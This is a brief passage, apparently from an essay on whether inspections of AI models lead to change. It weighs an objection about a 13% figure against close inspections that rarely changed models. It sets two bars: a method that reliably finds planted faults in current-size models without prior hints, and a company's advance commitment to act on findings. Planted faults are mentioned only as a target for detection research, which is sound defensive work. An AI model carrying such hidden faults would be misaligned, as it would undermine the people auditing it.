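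The objection rules out treating 13% as a measurement and drawing any comparison with letters to refused borrowers. It is less convincing for close inspections, where skilled people had full access and organisations still rarely changed a model because of what they read. Two developments would justify abandoning these cases as a starting point. One is a method that repeatedly finds planted faults in models of current size when its users don't know what to look for. The other is a company's commitment, made before the inspection, to act on what the method finds.
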